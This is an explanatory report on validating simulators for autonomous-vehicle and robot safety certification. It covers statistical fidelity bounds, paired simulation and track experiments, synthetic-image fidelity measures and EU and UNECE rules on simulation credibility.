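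Other fields separate the two uses of real data. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024), a presentation of US Food and Drug Administration guidance, lists calibration evidence separately from several kinds of validation results. In their review of driving research, Lambertenghi and colleagues also distinguish real-world information used to build a method from evidence used to evaluate it.

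### Limits of a fixed tolerance

REF treats errors in both directions alike, although Zhao and colleagues point out that missed hazards can be catastrophic while false alarms may be tolerable. They suggest that a definition reflecting this difference would make certification easier. Such a definition would mainly help simulators that overstate risk. The simulator in the example appears to understate it, and checking only for understatement would give it the same narrow pass, with an upper limit of 0.0197 on the understatement.

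Simulated and real tests can give similar failure rates while detecting very different failures. A total that doesn't separate kinds of failure can mislead even a cautious assessor. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a driverless car's plans. They show that when a log counts the monitor's mistakes without separating needless interventions from missed dangers, an assessor who tries to use the log conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

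Zhao and colleagues note that relative error often matters more than absolute error in real safety cases. In their example, the tolerance of 0.02 is more than half the observed road rate. If the road tests had produced only 2 near-misses in 500 scenarios, a simulator that produced none would still have passed easily.

A tolerance expressed as a ratio would prevent this. Tomek and colleagues cite the rule for drug bioequivalence, which requires the 90% interval for the ratio of two drugs' average measurements to fall between 0.80 and 1.25. The reconfigured simulator would fail a similar test, because the corresponding interval for its near-miss rate runs from about 0.55 to 1.33 times the road rate. But checking a ratio for rare failures would require a very large number of road scenarios. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, certifying a tolerance of a quarter of that rate would take more than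 600,000.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that the normal approximation becomes inaccurate when failures are rare. If neither the road tests nor the simulator show any failures, the simulator passes however small the tolerance. Yet 500 road scenarios without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues leave such cases to future work and suggest a Bayesian version of REF that would start from explicit beliefs about the real and simulated failure rates.

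### Two versions of the paper

The paper has two versions, which make claims of different strength. In the accepted manuscript, held in the repository of City St George's, University of London, Zhao and colleagues present REF as a way to certify that simulated and real results align, "ensuring simulation-based safety claims are statistically defensible". In the abstract published with the conference proceedings, they instead describe an example of formal reasoning and call it "a first step" towards supporting such claims.

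The calculations above support the more cautious position. The preprint with this abstract also changes the method. It still uses the 50,000 simulated runs to compute the interval for p_sim, 0.02685 to 0.02975, but omits the wider interval for p_real. It adds an eighth step, in which developers keep comparing the simulator with road data after the cars are in use and recertify the simulator if the two no longer agree.

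The preprint also warns that a small road sample may differ from real operation, and that a simulator with a similar error could then pass the check. A failed check is good evidence of a problem with either the simulator or the sample. To show that a simulator is faithful, developers would also need evidence that its physical models are appropriate and that it is well built.

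## Driving tests repeated in simulation and on a track

The near-misses in Zhao and colleagues' example are invented. Since 2020, several teams have collected real figures by running the same driving scenarios in a simulator and with a physical car. Their samples are small, but they show how often the simulated and real outcomes differ and, in a few cases, why.

### An automated car and a hesitating pedestrian

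In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, a 2019 version of Baidu's open-source driving software. They scanned part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, and recreated its streets in a simulator. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and walks on. Versions of the scenario differ only in how long the pedestrian waits before starting, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. A run counts as unsafe if the centre of the car comes within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so this covers close passes as well as collisions.

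The team simulated 1,294 versions, and about 2% were unsafe. They picked seven for the track: two unsafe ones, three safe ones whose settings were close to those of unsafe versions, and two safe ones surrounded by other safe versions. On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. About eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half day completing 23 test runs.

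| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 6 | 17 | 23 |

Of the 8 tests that failed in simulation, 5 (62.5%) also failed on the track, and of the 15 that passed in simulation, 14 (93.3%) also passed on the track. The car hit the dummy in one of the six unsafe track runs.

The difference f_real − f_sim is +1 for the single false clearance and −1 for each of the three false alarms. The average signed difference is (1 − 3)/23 = −0.087, so the unsafe rate was 8.7 percentage points higher in simulation than on the track. The average absolute difference is 4/23 = 0.174. False clearances make up 1/23 = 4.3% of all runs, or 1/15 = 6.7% of the runs that passed in simulation.

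The negative sign depends on which versions the team chose to test on the track. Versions that failed in simulation account for 35% of the track runs but only 2% of the original 1,294 versions. If the track results held for the original mix, the real unsafe rate would be 0.02 × 5/8 + 0.98 × 1/15 = 7.8%, almost four times the simulated rate, and the simulator would understate the risk. That figure is probably too high, because ten of the 15 track runs of versions that passed in simulation used versions picked for their closeness to unsafe ones. The other five runs all ended safely, but five safe runs are compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 45%.

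The false clearance came from a version in which the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, the second-widest margin of the seven versions. On the track, the distance fell to 1.94 metres in one of three runs. A tester who looked only at the simulated margin would have had little reason to try this version, but the team had a reason because neighbouring versions were unsafe.

### Distorted images on a model car

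In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) could run many more trials because their car was a radio-controlled model at one-sixteenth scale. It drove around an 11-metre indoor track, and the team built a simulated copy of the car and track. Three neural networks steered using camera images. Each could drive 50 laps without leaving the road, so the team made the task harder by altering the images during the lap. They used 19 distortions, such as blur, fog and changed brightness, at five strengths. They also tried adversarial images, which contain small changes computed to make a network steer the wrong way.

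| Change to the images | Laps in each setting | Failures in simulation | Failures on the track | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortions | 285 | 197 | 206 | +3.2 points |
| Adversarial changes | 36 | 32 | 22 | −27.8 points |
| All | 321 | 229 | 228 | −0.3 points |

The totals differ by one lap, although the simulator produced fewer failures than the track with distortions and far more with adversarial images. Stocco and colleagues suggest that carefully computed attacks are less effective on the track because real images are noisier and more varied. The gap also varied among distortions. Changes to brightness, contrast and colour saturation caused 27 failures in 45 simulated laps and 38 in 45 real ones, while reduced resolution caused 15 in simulation and 10 on the track.

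In a further analysis, 25 of 86 tests that succeeded in simulation failed on the track, so 29% of the simulated passes were false clearances. To find these failures with fewer physical trials, the team measured how much each network's steering predictions varied in simulation when they randomly switched off parts of the network. Repeating only the tests with above-median variation would have taken 42 track laps instead of 86 and found 21 of the 25 failures. In the four failures this would have missed, the car left the track and didn't recover.

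These figures don't isolate the simulator's errors, because the team trained each network twice, once on simulated laps and once on real laps. The simulated and physical cars therefore ran differently trained versions of each network, and some of the disagreement may come from that difference in training.

### Two similar failure rates with no failures in common

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested the same two driving systems in four settings: full simulation, a real car receiving simulated sensor data, a real car receiving real sensor data with virtual objects added, and fully real runs. Their small car had to stay on the road and avoid obstacles. One system was a single network that turned camera images into driving commands. The other found obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned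 a path around them.

| System and course | Fully real | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, real sensor data with virtual objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera, hard | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera, new room | 3/3 | 0/3 | Not run | 3/3 |
| Depth sensor, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Depth sensor, hard | 4/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 |
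| Depth sensor, new room | 0/3 | 0/3 | Not run | 0/3 |

*Each cell gives failures out of runs.*

The real car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the simulated car in 5 of 29, a signed gap of about 7 percentage points. But the simulator reproduced none of the real failures, because no combination produced both real and simulated failures. The average absolute gap is therefore 12/29, or about 41 percentage points. Since the runs repeat only six combinations, these percentages are weak evidence about driving in general.

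### How a discrepancy changes the outcome

On the hard course, the camera network failed every time it received simulated images, even with a real car. It never failed there with real images, so the simulated images caused the failures. The network had learned from real images of the room where these tests took place. In a new room, the real background was unfamiliar and the car left the road every time. The researchers think the simulator hid this problem because its visuals never changed.

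For the depth-sensor system, the researchers replaced the sensor's detections with the exact positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs on the hard course, where it had failed four before. Errors in detecting obstacles had therefore caused those failures, and the simulator had not reproduced these errors because its depth data was too clean.

The same team sent identical commands to the real and simulated cars. The real car's turning radius averaged 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 to the right, while the simulated car's averaged 0.98 in both directions. The real car steered unevenly, which the simulator did not model. Even so, when both cars were given the exact positions of the obstacles, their paths on the hard course differed by only 0.25 metres, down from 1.37. A car can correct for a wide turn by repeatedly checking its position, but this doesn't help it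 avoid an obstacle it hasn't detected.

Stocco and colleagues point out that a real car's motors and steering take time to respond, a delay that their simulator lacked. Their car drove at up to 1.4 metres per second on a road 52 centimetres wide. At top speed, a delay of a tenth of a second would let it travel 14 centimetres, more than a quarter of the road's width. At GoMentum, the equipment could not start the dummy automatically, so a person started it when a timer ran out. The dummy moved at 1 metre per second, so starting it half a second late would leave it half a metre behind its simulated counterpart. The driving software also adds variation. When Fremont and colleagues simulated the same run five times, the car's path changed each time, although the simulator was deterministic.

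**Other road users.** None of these experiments tested whether simulated people react to a car as real ones do. The model cars drove with no traffic or around stationary obstacles, and the dummy pedestrian at GoMentum followed a preset path and could not react. After replaying the six unsafe track runs, the GoMentum team attributed four of them to Apollo's planning, which alternated between giving way to the pedestrian and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The collision followed a failure to detect the dummy for at least a second. The planning and prediction failures depend on what the pedestrian does next, and a real person might jump back as the car edged forward, or hurry across.

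### Errors near the safety threshold

A simulation error changes the verdict only if it moves the outcome across the safety threshold, which was 2.5 metres in these tests. In one run at GoMentum, the car stayed 14.38 metres from the pedestrian on the track and 4.78 metres in simulation, so both results were safe despite the 9.6-metre discrepancy. In another, the distances were 3.24 metres on the track and 1.91 metres in simulation. The discrepancy was only 1.33 metres, but the simulated distance fell below the threshold, producing a false alarm.

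Some track results were close to the threshold. One run was unsafe by 6 centimetres, which the dummy covers in 0.06 seconds, so starting the dummy slightly earlier or later might have made the run safe. Another run stayed above the threshold by 29 centimetres. If the team had set the threshold at 2.8 metres, that run would have been a second false clearance.

Testers can guard against such errors by requiring a simulated pass to have a margin larger than the greatest possible deviation between the simulated and real paths. Fremont and colleagues measured that deviation for four track runs with the Skorokhod metric, which compares the position and timing of two paths where they differ most. The average deviations ranged from about 5 to 11, in units that combine metres and seconds, while the largest simulated margin among the seven versions was 3.45 metres. The researchers concluded that their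 simulator was not yet accurate enough to guarantee the real car's behaviour.

### Why a realistic image can lead to a different decision

Making simulated images look more real is an obvious response to these failures, but appearance alone doesn't determine what a network does. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, separate the two with formal definitions. Let s be a synthetic image, r a real image of the same scenario, and N the network under test. The synthetic image has *input-value fidelity* if, for at least one such r,

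D_in(s, r) ≤ ε_in,

where D_in measures the difference between the images and ε_in is a chosen tolerance. It has *output-value fidelity* if, for at least one such r,

D_out(N(s), N(r)) ≤ ε_out,

where D_out measures the difference between the network's outputs.

Input-value fidelity guarantees output-value fidelity only if every image within some distance of s produces nearly the same output (the network is robust around s) and ε_in is no larger than that distance. Adversarial images show that many networks lack this robustness, since a change too small for a person to notice can alter the output. A car can therefore brake for one image and not for another that looks the same to an engineer.

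Output-value fidelity has its own weakness, because a single matching real image satisfies it. If a network detects a pedestrian in a synthetic image but misses them in nine out of ten real images of the same scenario, the synthetic image still meets the definition because the network's outputs match on the tenth. Cheng and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by comparing each synthetic image with one particular real image.

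The researchers also define *safety-aware fidelity*, which ignores disagreements that don't matter for safety, such as a distant car that the network detects in only one of the images. In one real street photograph, the network missed two of the six cars that were close enough to matter. It found both in the synthetic version, so a simulated test would have hidden the problem. Across 90 image pairs, adjusting the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images reduced disagreements only modestly. For one network and one set of synthetic images, the worst settings produced 123 disagreements and the best 105. The best settings differed between networks, so a developer who replaces the network may have to adjust the simulator again. The researchers chose and scored the settings on the same 90 pairs, so even this improvement may not carry over to new images.

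A network can produce the same output for a real image and its synthetic version for different reasons. It might steer left because of a pedestrian in the real image but because of a road sign in the synthetic one, and the outputs may then diverge if the sign disappears. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called *Decisive Feature Fidelity* to detect such cases. For each image, an algorithm searches several times for the smallest set of pixels whose replacement would change the network's output, then averages the results into a coarse map of the regions that mattered. The measure is the difference between the maps for the real and synthetic images, so a smaller value means that the network relied on more similar evidence.

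The comparison used 2,126 pairs of real street images and synthetic copies. One network steered, another found the drivable road and a third found lane lines. If similar outputs reliably meant similar evidence, the correlation between output agreement and the difference in evidence maps would be close to −1. On image pairs held back for testing, it was −0.21, −0.09 and +0.13. In one example, adjusting a synthetic image to match the network's output cut the output error for drivable road by 74% but increased the difference in evidence by 16%.

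Part of the weak correlation may come from the search algorithm, which gives somewhat different maps each time. Safaei and colleagues also used a relative pass mark, set so that 90% or 95% of the synthetic images in their calibration set would pass. Passing therefore means only that an image is no worse than most others. The experiments used single camera images, and no car drove in response to them. They can show that a network relies on different evidence in simulation, but not how often this would cause a collision.

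### What 235 studies measured

In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 107 of the 235 studies compared sensor data or object detection, 96 compared driving behaviour such as speed or path, and 37 compared vehicle dynamics. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions or near-misses, and 23 reported no measurements. Nine studies combined at least three of the four kinds of measurement, and three of those combined all four.

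Even a study that measures all four may not show which discrepancy changed the verdict. If simulated images are too clean and the simulated car turns too tightly, either error could explain a difference in failure rates, or the two could partly cancel each other out. To find out, researchers have to change one part of the test while holding the rest fixed, as the small-car team did when they gave the planner exact obstacle positions. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine from their data how many of the 235 studies had traced a discrepancy through the car's behaviour to the verdict.

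In most of the studies (179), researchers were instead trying to reduce the gap. To connect discrepancies with verdicts, the review calls for shared collections of paired simulated and physical runs. These would include full tables of passes and failures and keep routine scenarios separate from those near a safety threshold. Such collections would be slow to build. At GoMentum's pace of about 25 runs in half a day, the 500 road scenarios in Zhao and colleagues' example would take ten working days, not counting the time to set up each new scenario.

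## What vehicle regulators ask before accepting simulated tests

A manufacturer seeking approval for a driverless vehicle in Europe can use simulation as evidence, but must first persuade an approval authority that the simulator is credible. European Union rules require the manufacturer to compare the simulator with physical tests. The manufacturer decides how much difference is acceptable, and the rules give no method for converting a measured difference into an error in the estimated failure rate.

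### The rules in late 2026

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area or along a set route between two points, and cars that park themselves. It uses *type approval*, in which an authority approves a design and the manufacturer may then sell vehicles built to it. Until this year, a manufacturer could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type annually in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to unlimited numbers of self-parking vehicles and added technical requirements for them. The 2026 regulation took effect on 24 March, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). It did not change the 2022 regulation's provisions on the credibility of simulation.

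Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, adopted its own framework on 24 June 2026. It consists of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that use type approval, and a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in use. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by a company that sells testing software, gives January 2027 as the deadline for meeting it. Guidance on interpreting both texts was still a draft when GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) listed it for a working-party meeting in September.

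The UN rules also require simulation tools to meet credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A late amendment to the Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), proposed that manufacturers document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. The rules centre on a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

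### How a manufacturer shows that a simulator is credible

The EU regulation sets out the credibility assessment in detail. The manufacturer carries out most of the assessment and records it in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority, or a testing organisation acting for it, assesses the handbook and may run its own physical tests.

A manufacturer that wants to test emergency braking in a simulator must state what the tests are meant to show, which assumptions are built into the simulator, how accurate it needs to be, and over what range of speeds, weather and other conditions it has been compared with reality. The manufacturer must also consider how badly someone could be hurt if the simulator were wrong, and how much the approval depends on simulated results. Some tools need a full credibility assessment, some need none, and for those in between the assessor decides. The process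 defines an "envelope" of uses for which the simulator counts as evidence, so a simulator accepted for braking on dry roads would not automatically count for braking on ice.

The manufacturer must show that the people who validate the simulator and those who run tests on it are suitably trained. The authority "may not substitute its judgment" for the manufacturer's on this point. Instead, the manufacturer must show that it follows a quality standard such as ISO 9001. It must also keep every version of the simulator that produced certification data, and trace each result to the version and settings used. If the simulator contains random elements, the manufacturer must measure how much results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly.

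The handbook must describe the data used to tune the simulator and the data used to validate it. The regulation doesn't require the manufacturer to keep the two separate, though doing so would guard against overfitting. It calls for enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs the same way in other scenarios, but it sets no minimum number and doesn't specify how to demonstrate this consistency.

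Software verification checks whether the programs calculate what their designers intended. The manufacturer looks for faults in the code, estimates numerical errors such as rounding, and searches for combinations of inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour. It also varies the inputs to find those that affect the results most. If a small change in tyre friction turns a safe stop into a collision, the friction estimate needs particular care. A program can pass all these checks and still use the wrong friction value for a wet road, so verification alone cannot show that the simulator matches reality.

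To validate a simulator against physical tests, the manufacturer chooses what to compare (such as detection rates, positions, speeds or the moment braking starts), which statistics summarise the match, and what threshold they must meet. It may validate the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings separately, or the whole system together. Separate checks can miss how errors combine. A small error in when a pedestrian is detected and another in when the brakes respond may each be acceptable, yet together turn a near-miss into a collision. The authority must assess the manufacturer's evidence and may also run physical tests to check the complete simulator.

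**Uncertainty.** Finally, the manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, tuned settings and basic design, then calculates how much it could change the results. For the basic design, the regulation suggests comparing different ways of modelling the same thing. This can reveal errors that the models don't share, but two models that both leave out camera glare may agree closely and still be wrong.

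### Who chooses the tolerance

The EU regulation sets no numerical tolerance for the difference between simulated and real outcomes. The manufacturer must provide "justification that the tolerance for sim-real correlation is acceptable" for the purpose of the test. The manufacturer sets this tolerance while analysing the simulator, before validation, but doesn't have to register it with the authority before seeing the results.

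An authority would also need to check the size and direction of the difference between simulated and real results, because the two can correlate strongly even when the simulator consistently understates failures.

One tolerance would not suit every simulator because, as the GoMentum tests showed, a small discrepancy near a safety threshold can matter more than a large one far from it. The effect of an error can also vary within a single use. When a vehicle travelling 60 km/h slower cuts in front of an automated car with belted passengers, the regulation requires the car to avoid a collision if more than 1.64 seconds remain before impact. This limit assumes that the car takes 0.1 seconds to start braking and 0.3 seconds more to reach full braking, then slows by 6 metres per second every second.

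Suppose the simulated car is set to start braking after 0.1 seconds, but the real one takes 0.2. With 1.64 seconds left before a collision, the simulated car just avoids the other vehicle, while the real car hits it at a relative speed of about 16 km/h. The simulation is therefore wrong about whether the car avoids a collision at the limit that matters for approval, even though an average error of 0.1 seconds might look acceptable across all braking tests.

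The regulation partly addresses this by requiring the manufacturer to introduce "proper safety margins", depending on the uncertainty in the simulated results. In this example, a margin of at least 0.1 seconds would remove the false clearance. However, the regulation gives no formula for the margin and doesn't say that it must cover the measured difference between simulation and reality. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues' Risk Estimation Fidelity procedure widens the final estimate by the tolerance.

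### From a credible simulator to an acceptable risk

The manufacturer must ultimately show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The regulation defines this risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in similar service. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria itself, using accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the technology.

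A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, as a possible indicative criterion. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice. Showing with 95% confidence that the death rate is below this figure would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death, or about 34 years for a hundred vehicles driving day and night.

Simulation could supply those hours quickly, but manufacturers don't have to calculate how far the simulator might understate the death rate as part of the credibility assessment. Approval under these rules is therefore based on a judgement about several kinds of evidence, and doesn't certify that the death rate is below a stated bound at a stated confidence level.

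### A proposal for a numerical certificate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that regulators should demand such a certificate. They object that major AI rules, including the EU's AI Act, state neither an acceptable failure probability nor a technical method for checking that a system meets it. Their survey doesn't cover the EU vehicle regulation, although their main example is automatic emergency braking. For vehicles, the indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ partly fills the first gap. The lack of a method largely remains, because the credibility assessment describes the evidence a manufacturer should provide but not how to calculate the final failure rate.

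Levy and Perl propose a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs that the certificate will cover, ε. For a braking system, ε might include camera images with a certain amount of glare, noise or damage to the lens. They want these choices made in public because how much risk to accept is a value judgement that engineers shouldn't make alone.

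In the second stage, the developer estimates how often the system fails within that range. The RoMA tool takes an image that the network classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to do so, RoMA uses the distribution to estimate how often an alteration would cause a mistake. A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of images, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate an upper bound. The system passes if the bound is no higher than δ. Neither tool needs access to the network's internals, so an outside body could repeat the test.

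The braking example sets δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a standard borrowed from aviation. Levy and Perl describe the procedure but report no measured failure rate for a braking system. They note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the necessary sample size in advance. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, it gives

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images,

even if the estimated failure rate is zero. At a million images per second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The formula for failure-free driving would bring the requirement down to about 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure. Either way, the result is a probability per image, so the developer would still have to convert it into a rate per hour.

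The assumption of a normal distribution is another weak point. At such low probabilities, RoMA has to extrapolate far beyond the scores it has observed, and a distribution can look normal in a sample while having more extreme values than the normal curve predicts. Hoeffding's inequality accounts for random variation in which images the developer sampled, but not for errors in this extrapolation. In a test on a language model, RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

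### What the statistical bound leaves out

The bound does not cover differences between the sampled inputs and real use. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it applies only within the agreed range, and that a material change in real conditions would immediately invalidate the certified failure rate. The sampled inputs can also be unrealistic from the start. If the developer simulates glare by brightening part of an image, but real glare also hides a pedestrian's outline, the network may fail more often on the road than in the test.

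The assumed mix of conditions can also be wrong. Levy and Perl combine the failure probabilities for glare, lens damage and sensor noise, weighting each by how often that condition occurs. If low sun is three times as common on a route as the developer assumed, glare contributes three times as much to the real failure rate. The statistical bound doesn't allow for errors in these weights.

The procedure also starts only with images that the network classifies correctly. If the network misses 1 in 100 pedestrians in unaltered images, a separate test would have to count those failures. A correct classification does not guarantee that the car stops in time, because stopping also depends on its brakes, its speed and the road surface.

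Levy and Perl suggest adding a monitor that detects conditions outside the certified range and brings the vehicle to a safe stop. This could reduce the danger from unfamiliar conditions, but the monitor would need its own evidence. If it failed to detect unusual glare, for example, the car would keep driving outside the certified range.

### Tests and monitoring outside the simulator

Under the EU regulation, type approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations", and simulation cannot replace the required physical tests. The authority must conduct or witness these tests, which depend on where the vehicle will operate. They include scenarios in which a pedestrian crosses at 5 km/h, a cyclist crosses at 15 km/h and another vehicle cuts in. The authority chooses combinations of conditions such as speed and road curvature, so the manufacturer cannot select only favourable cases. It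 also checks the vehicle's general behaviour in real traffic.

These tests can reveal a serious fault that the simulator missed, but they are far too few to measure the rate of rare failures. The authority therefore also examines how the manufacturer finds and manages hazards. The manufacturer must hold a certificate for its safety management system, valid for at most three years, and show that it regularly carries out independent internal audits. A good process makes engineers more likely to notice errors in a simulator, but it doesn't limit how large those errors can be.

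Monitoring after approval is the most direct check on the earlier evidence. The manufacturer must report safety-critical occurrences without delay, including collisions in which someone needs medical assistance. Each year it must also show that the vehicle's performance in service is consistent with the assessment before its release. If simulated tests had missed a common cause of injuries, these reports could reveal it.

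A problem would take longer to show up in the number of deaths. If 1,500 vehicles each drove for ten hours a day, they would cover about 5.5 million hours in a year. At the indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the expected number of deaths would be 0.55. If the true rate were twice as high, the expected number would be 1.1, but there would still be about a one-in-three chance of a year with no deaths. A larger fleet would produce the evidence sooner, but it would also expose more people to the risk in the meantime.

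## Robot certificates that assume a limit on the gap

The EU vehicle rules require a safety margin for errors in the simulator but leave its size to the manufacturer. Roboticists have proposed ways to calculate such a margin. They start with a limit on how much simulation and reality can differ, which they measure or assume, and widen the simulated result to allow for it. The certificate depends on whether that limit holds where the robot is used.

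### The largest mismatch in a random sample

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure the gap between a robot's simulated and real motion. They start the robot in a state s (its position and heading), give it a command u, and record its new state a fraction of a second later. The mismatch is the distance between the recorded state and the one their simulator predicts. They repeat the measurement for N random pairs of state and command, and use the largest mismatch, Λ, as the limit on the gap.

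With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new mismatch from the same distribution is within Λ, the largest of N samples, with probability at least 1 − ε. This guarantee fails only if Λ is below the level that a share ε of all mismatches exceed. All N samples must then be below that level, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.05 and N = 59, this is 0.95^59 ≈ 0.048, so the confidence is about 95%. The formula is the same as the one for failure-free driving, with an excessive mismatch in place of a death.

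Akella and colleagues then add the mismatch to the simulator as a disturbance. If M(s, u) is the simulator's original prediction, the new one is

s_next = M(s, u) + d, where |d| ≤ Λ.

The simulator picks a new random d at every step. A controller that steers very close to obstacles will now sometimes hit them, so engineers have to redesign it to leave more room. To certify the new controller, they run it in random simulated scenarios and apply the same formula. If 300 runs end without a crash, they can be 95% confident that at least 99% of such runs are safe.

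The team tried this on a four-legged robot and on a small wheeled robot at the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that researchers can use remotely. The simulator modeled each as a point that drives forward and turns. The robots had to reach a goal without hitting anything.

| | Wheeled robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Real motion samples used to set Λ | 600 | 100 |
| Share of new mismatches within Λ | At least 99.5% | At least 97% |
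| Share of simulated runs that are safe | At least 99% | At least 99% |
| Obstacles | 10 fixed, 3 moving | 5 fixed |
| Real test runs | 40 | 10 |
| Real failures | 0 | 0 |
| Upper bound on failure rate from the real runs alone | 7.2% | 26% |

*All bounds have 95% confidence.*

For the wheeled robot, Λ was 0.198, which combines errors in position and heading. The team checked this value against 2,400 samples and found that it covered at least 99.5% of them. The real test runs are encouraging but too few to confirm a failure rate below 1%.

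### From one step to a whole run

The guarantee for Λ covers a single step, but a run in these tests could last 200 steps. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of exceeding Λ, only 37% of 200-step runs would stay within it throughout. At 3% per step, the share would be 0.2%. A mismatch larger than Λ doesn't always cause a collision, but the simulated runs never include such a mismatch.

*Robustness without Wrinkles* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that handle ropes and cloth. The method divides the allowed error probability δ by the number of steps T, so that the chance of an excessive error anywhere in the run is at most δ. For a total error probability of 5% over 200 steps, the limit for each step is 0.025%. By Akella and colleagues' formula, a tester would need about 12,000 samples of real motion to show this with 95% confidence.

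The test result also depends on how the simulator chooses disturbances. Random errors partly cancel over a run, but real errors may keep pushing the robot the same way, as with the model car that turned more tightly to the right than to the left. If nothing corrects them, 200 errors of 1 centimetre in random directions typically add up to about 14 centimetres, while 200 in the same direction add up to 2 metres. A controller that passes with random disturbances can therefore fail with persistent ones that are no larger. To rule this out, a tester would have to show that the controller is safe for every sequence of disturbances within the limit. Akella and colleagues write only that controllers that do well in the modified simulator "should likely" do well on hardware.

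### A limit on the difference in failure rates

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) sets a limit on the difference in outcomes instead. It treats the simulator as a random number generator that produces one score per run, so the method works for any robot, however complex its motion.

The analysis begins with the case where the simulator is exact. If k of n independent runs fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is the largest rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of at least δ. This exact binomial bound holds with confidence 1 − δ.

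They then allow the real distribution of scores to differ from the simulated one. Their measure is the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For every possible score, it compares the share of simulated runs at or below that score with the share of real runs at or below it, and takes the largest excess of the simulated share over the real one. Higher scores are worse, so only a shift towards worse real outcomes counts. For a yes-or-no score, limiting this distance to α simply means that

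real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + α.

So α is an upper limit on the sim-to-real gap itself, and the new bound is the old one plus α.

Suppose a delivery robot collides on 5 of 1,000 simulated trips, a rate of 0.5%. The 95% upper bound on the simulated collision rate is about 1.05%. If the tester assumes that the real rate is at most one percentage point higher than the simulated one, the bound on the real rate is about 2.05%. With 100,000 simulated trips and the same observed rate, the bound on the real rate falls only to about 1.54%.

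Without the allowance, the bound can hold far less often than its stated confidence. If the true simulated rate is 0.5% and the real rate is 1.5%, the unadjusted 95% bound from 1,000 runs is at or above the real rate only about 7% of the time.

The method also works for graded scores, such as stopping distance. To bound at least 90% of real stopping distances when α = 0.05, the tester uses the bound for 95% of simulated ones. When α is 0.10 or more, the method can't bound 90% of real stopping distances, because the tester would need a bound that covers every simulated stop.

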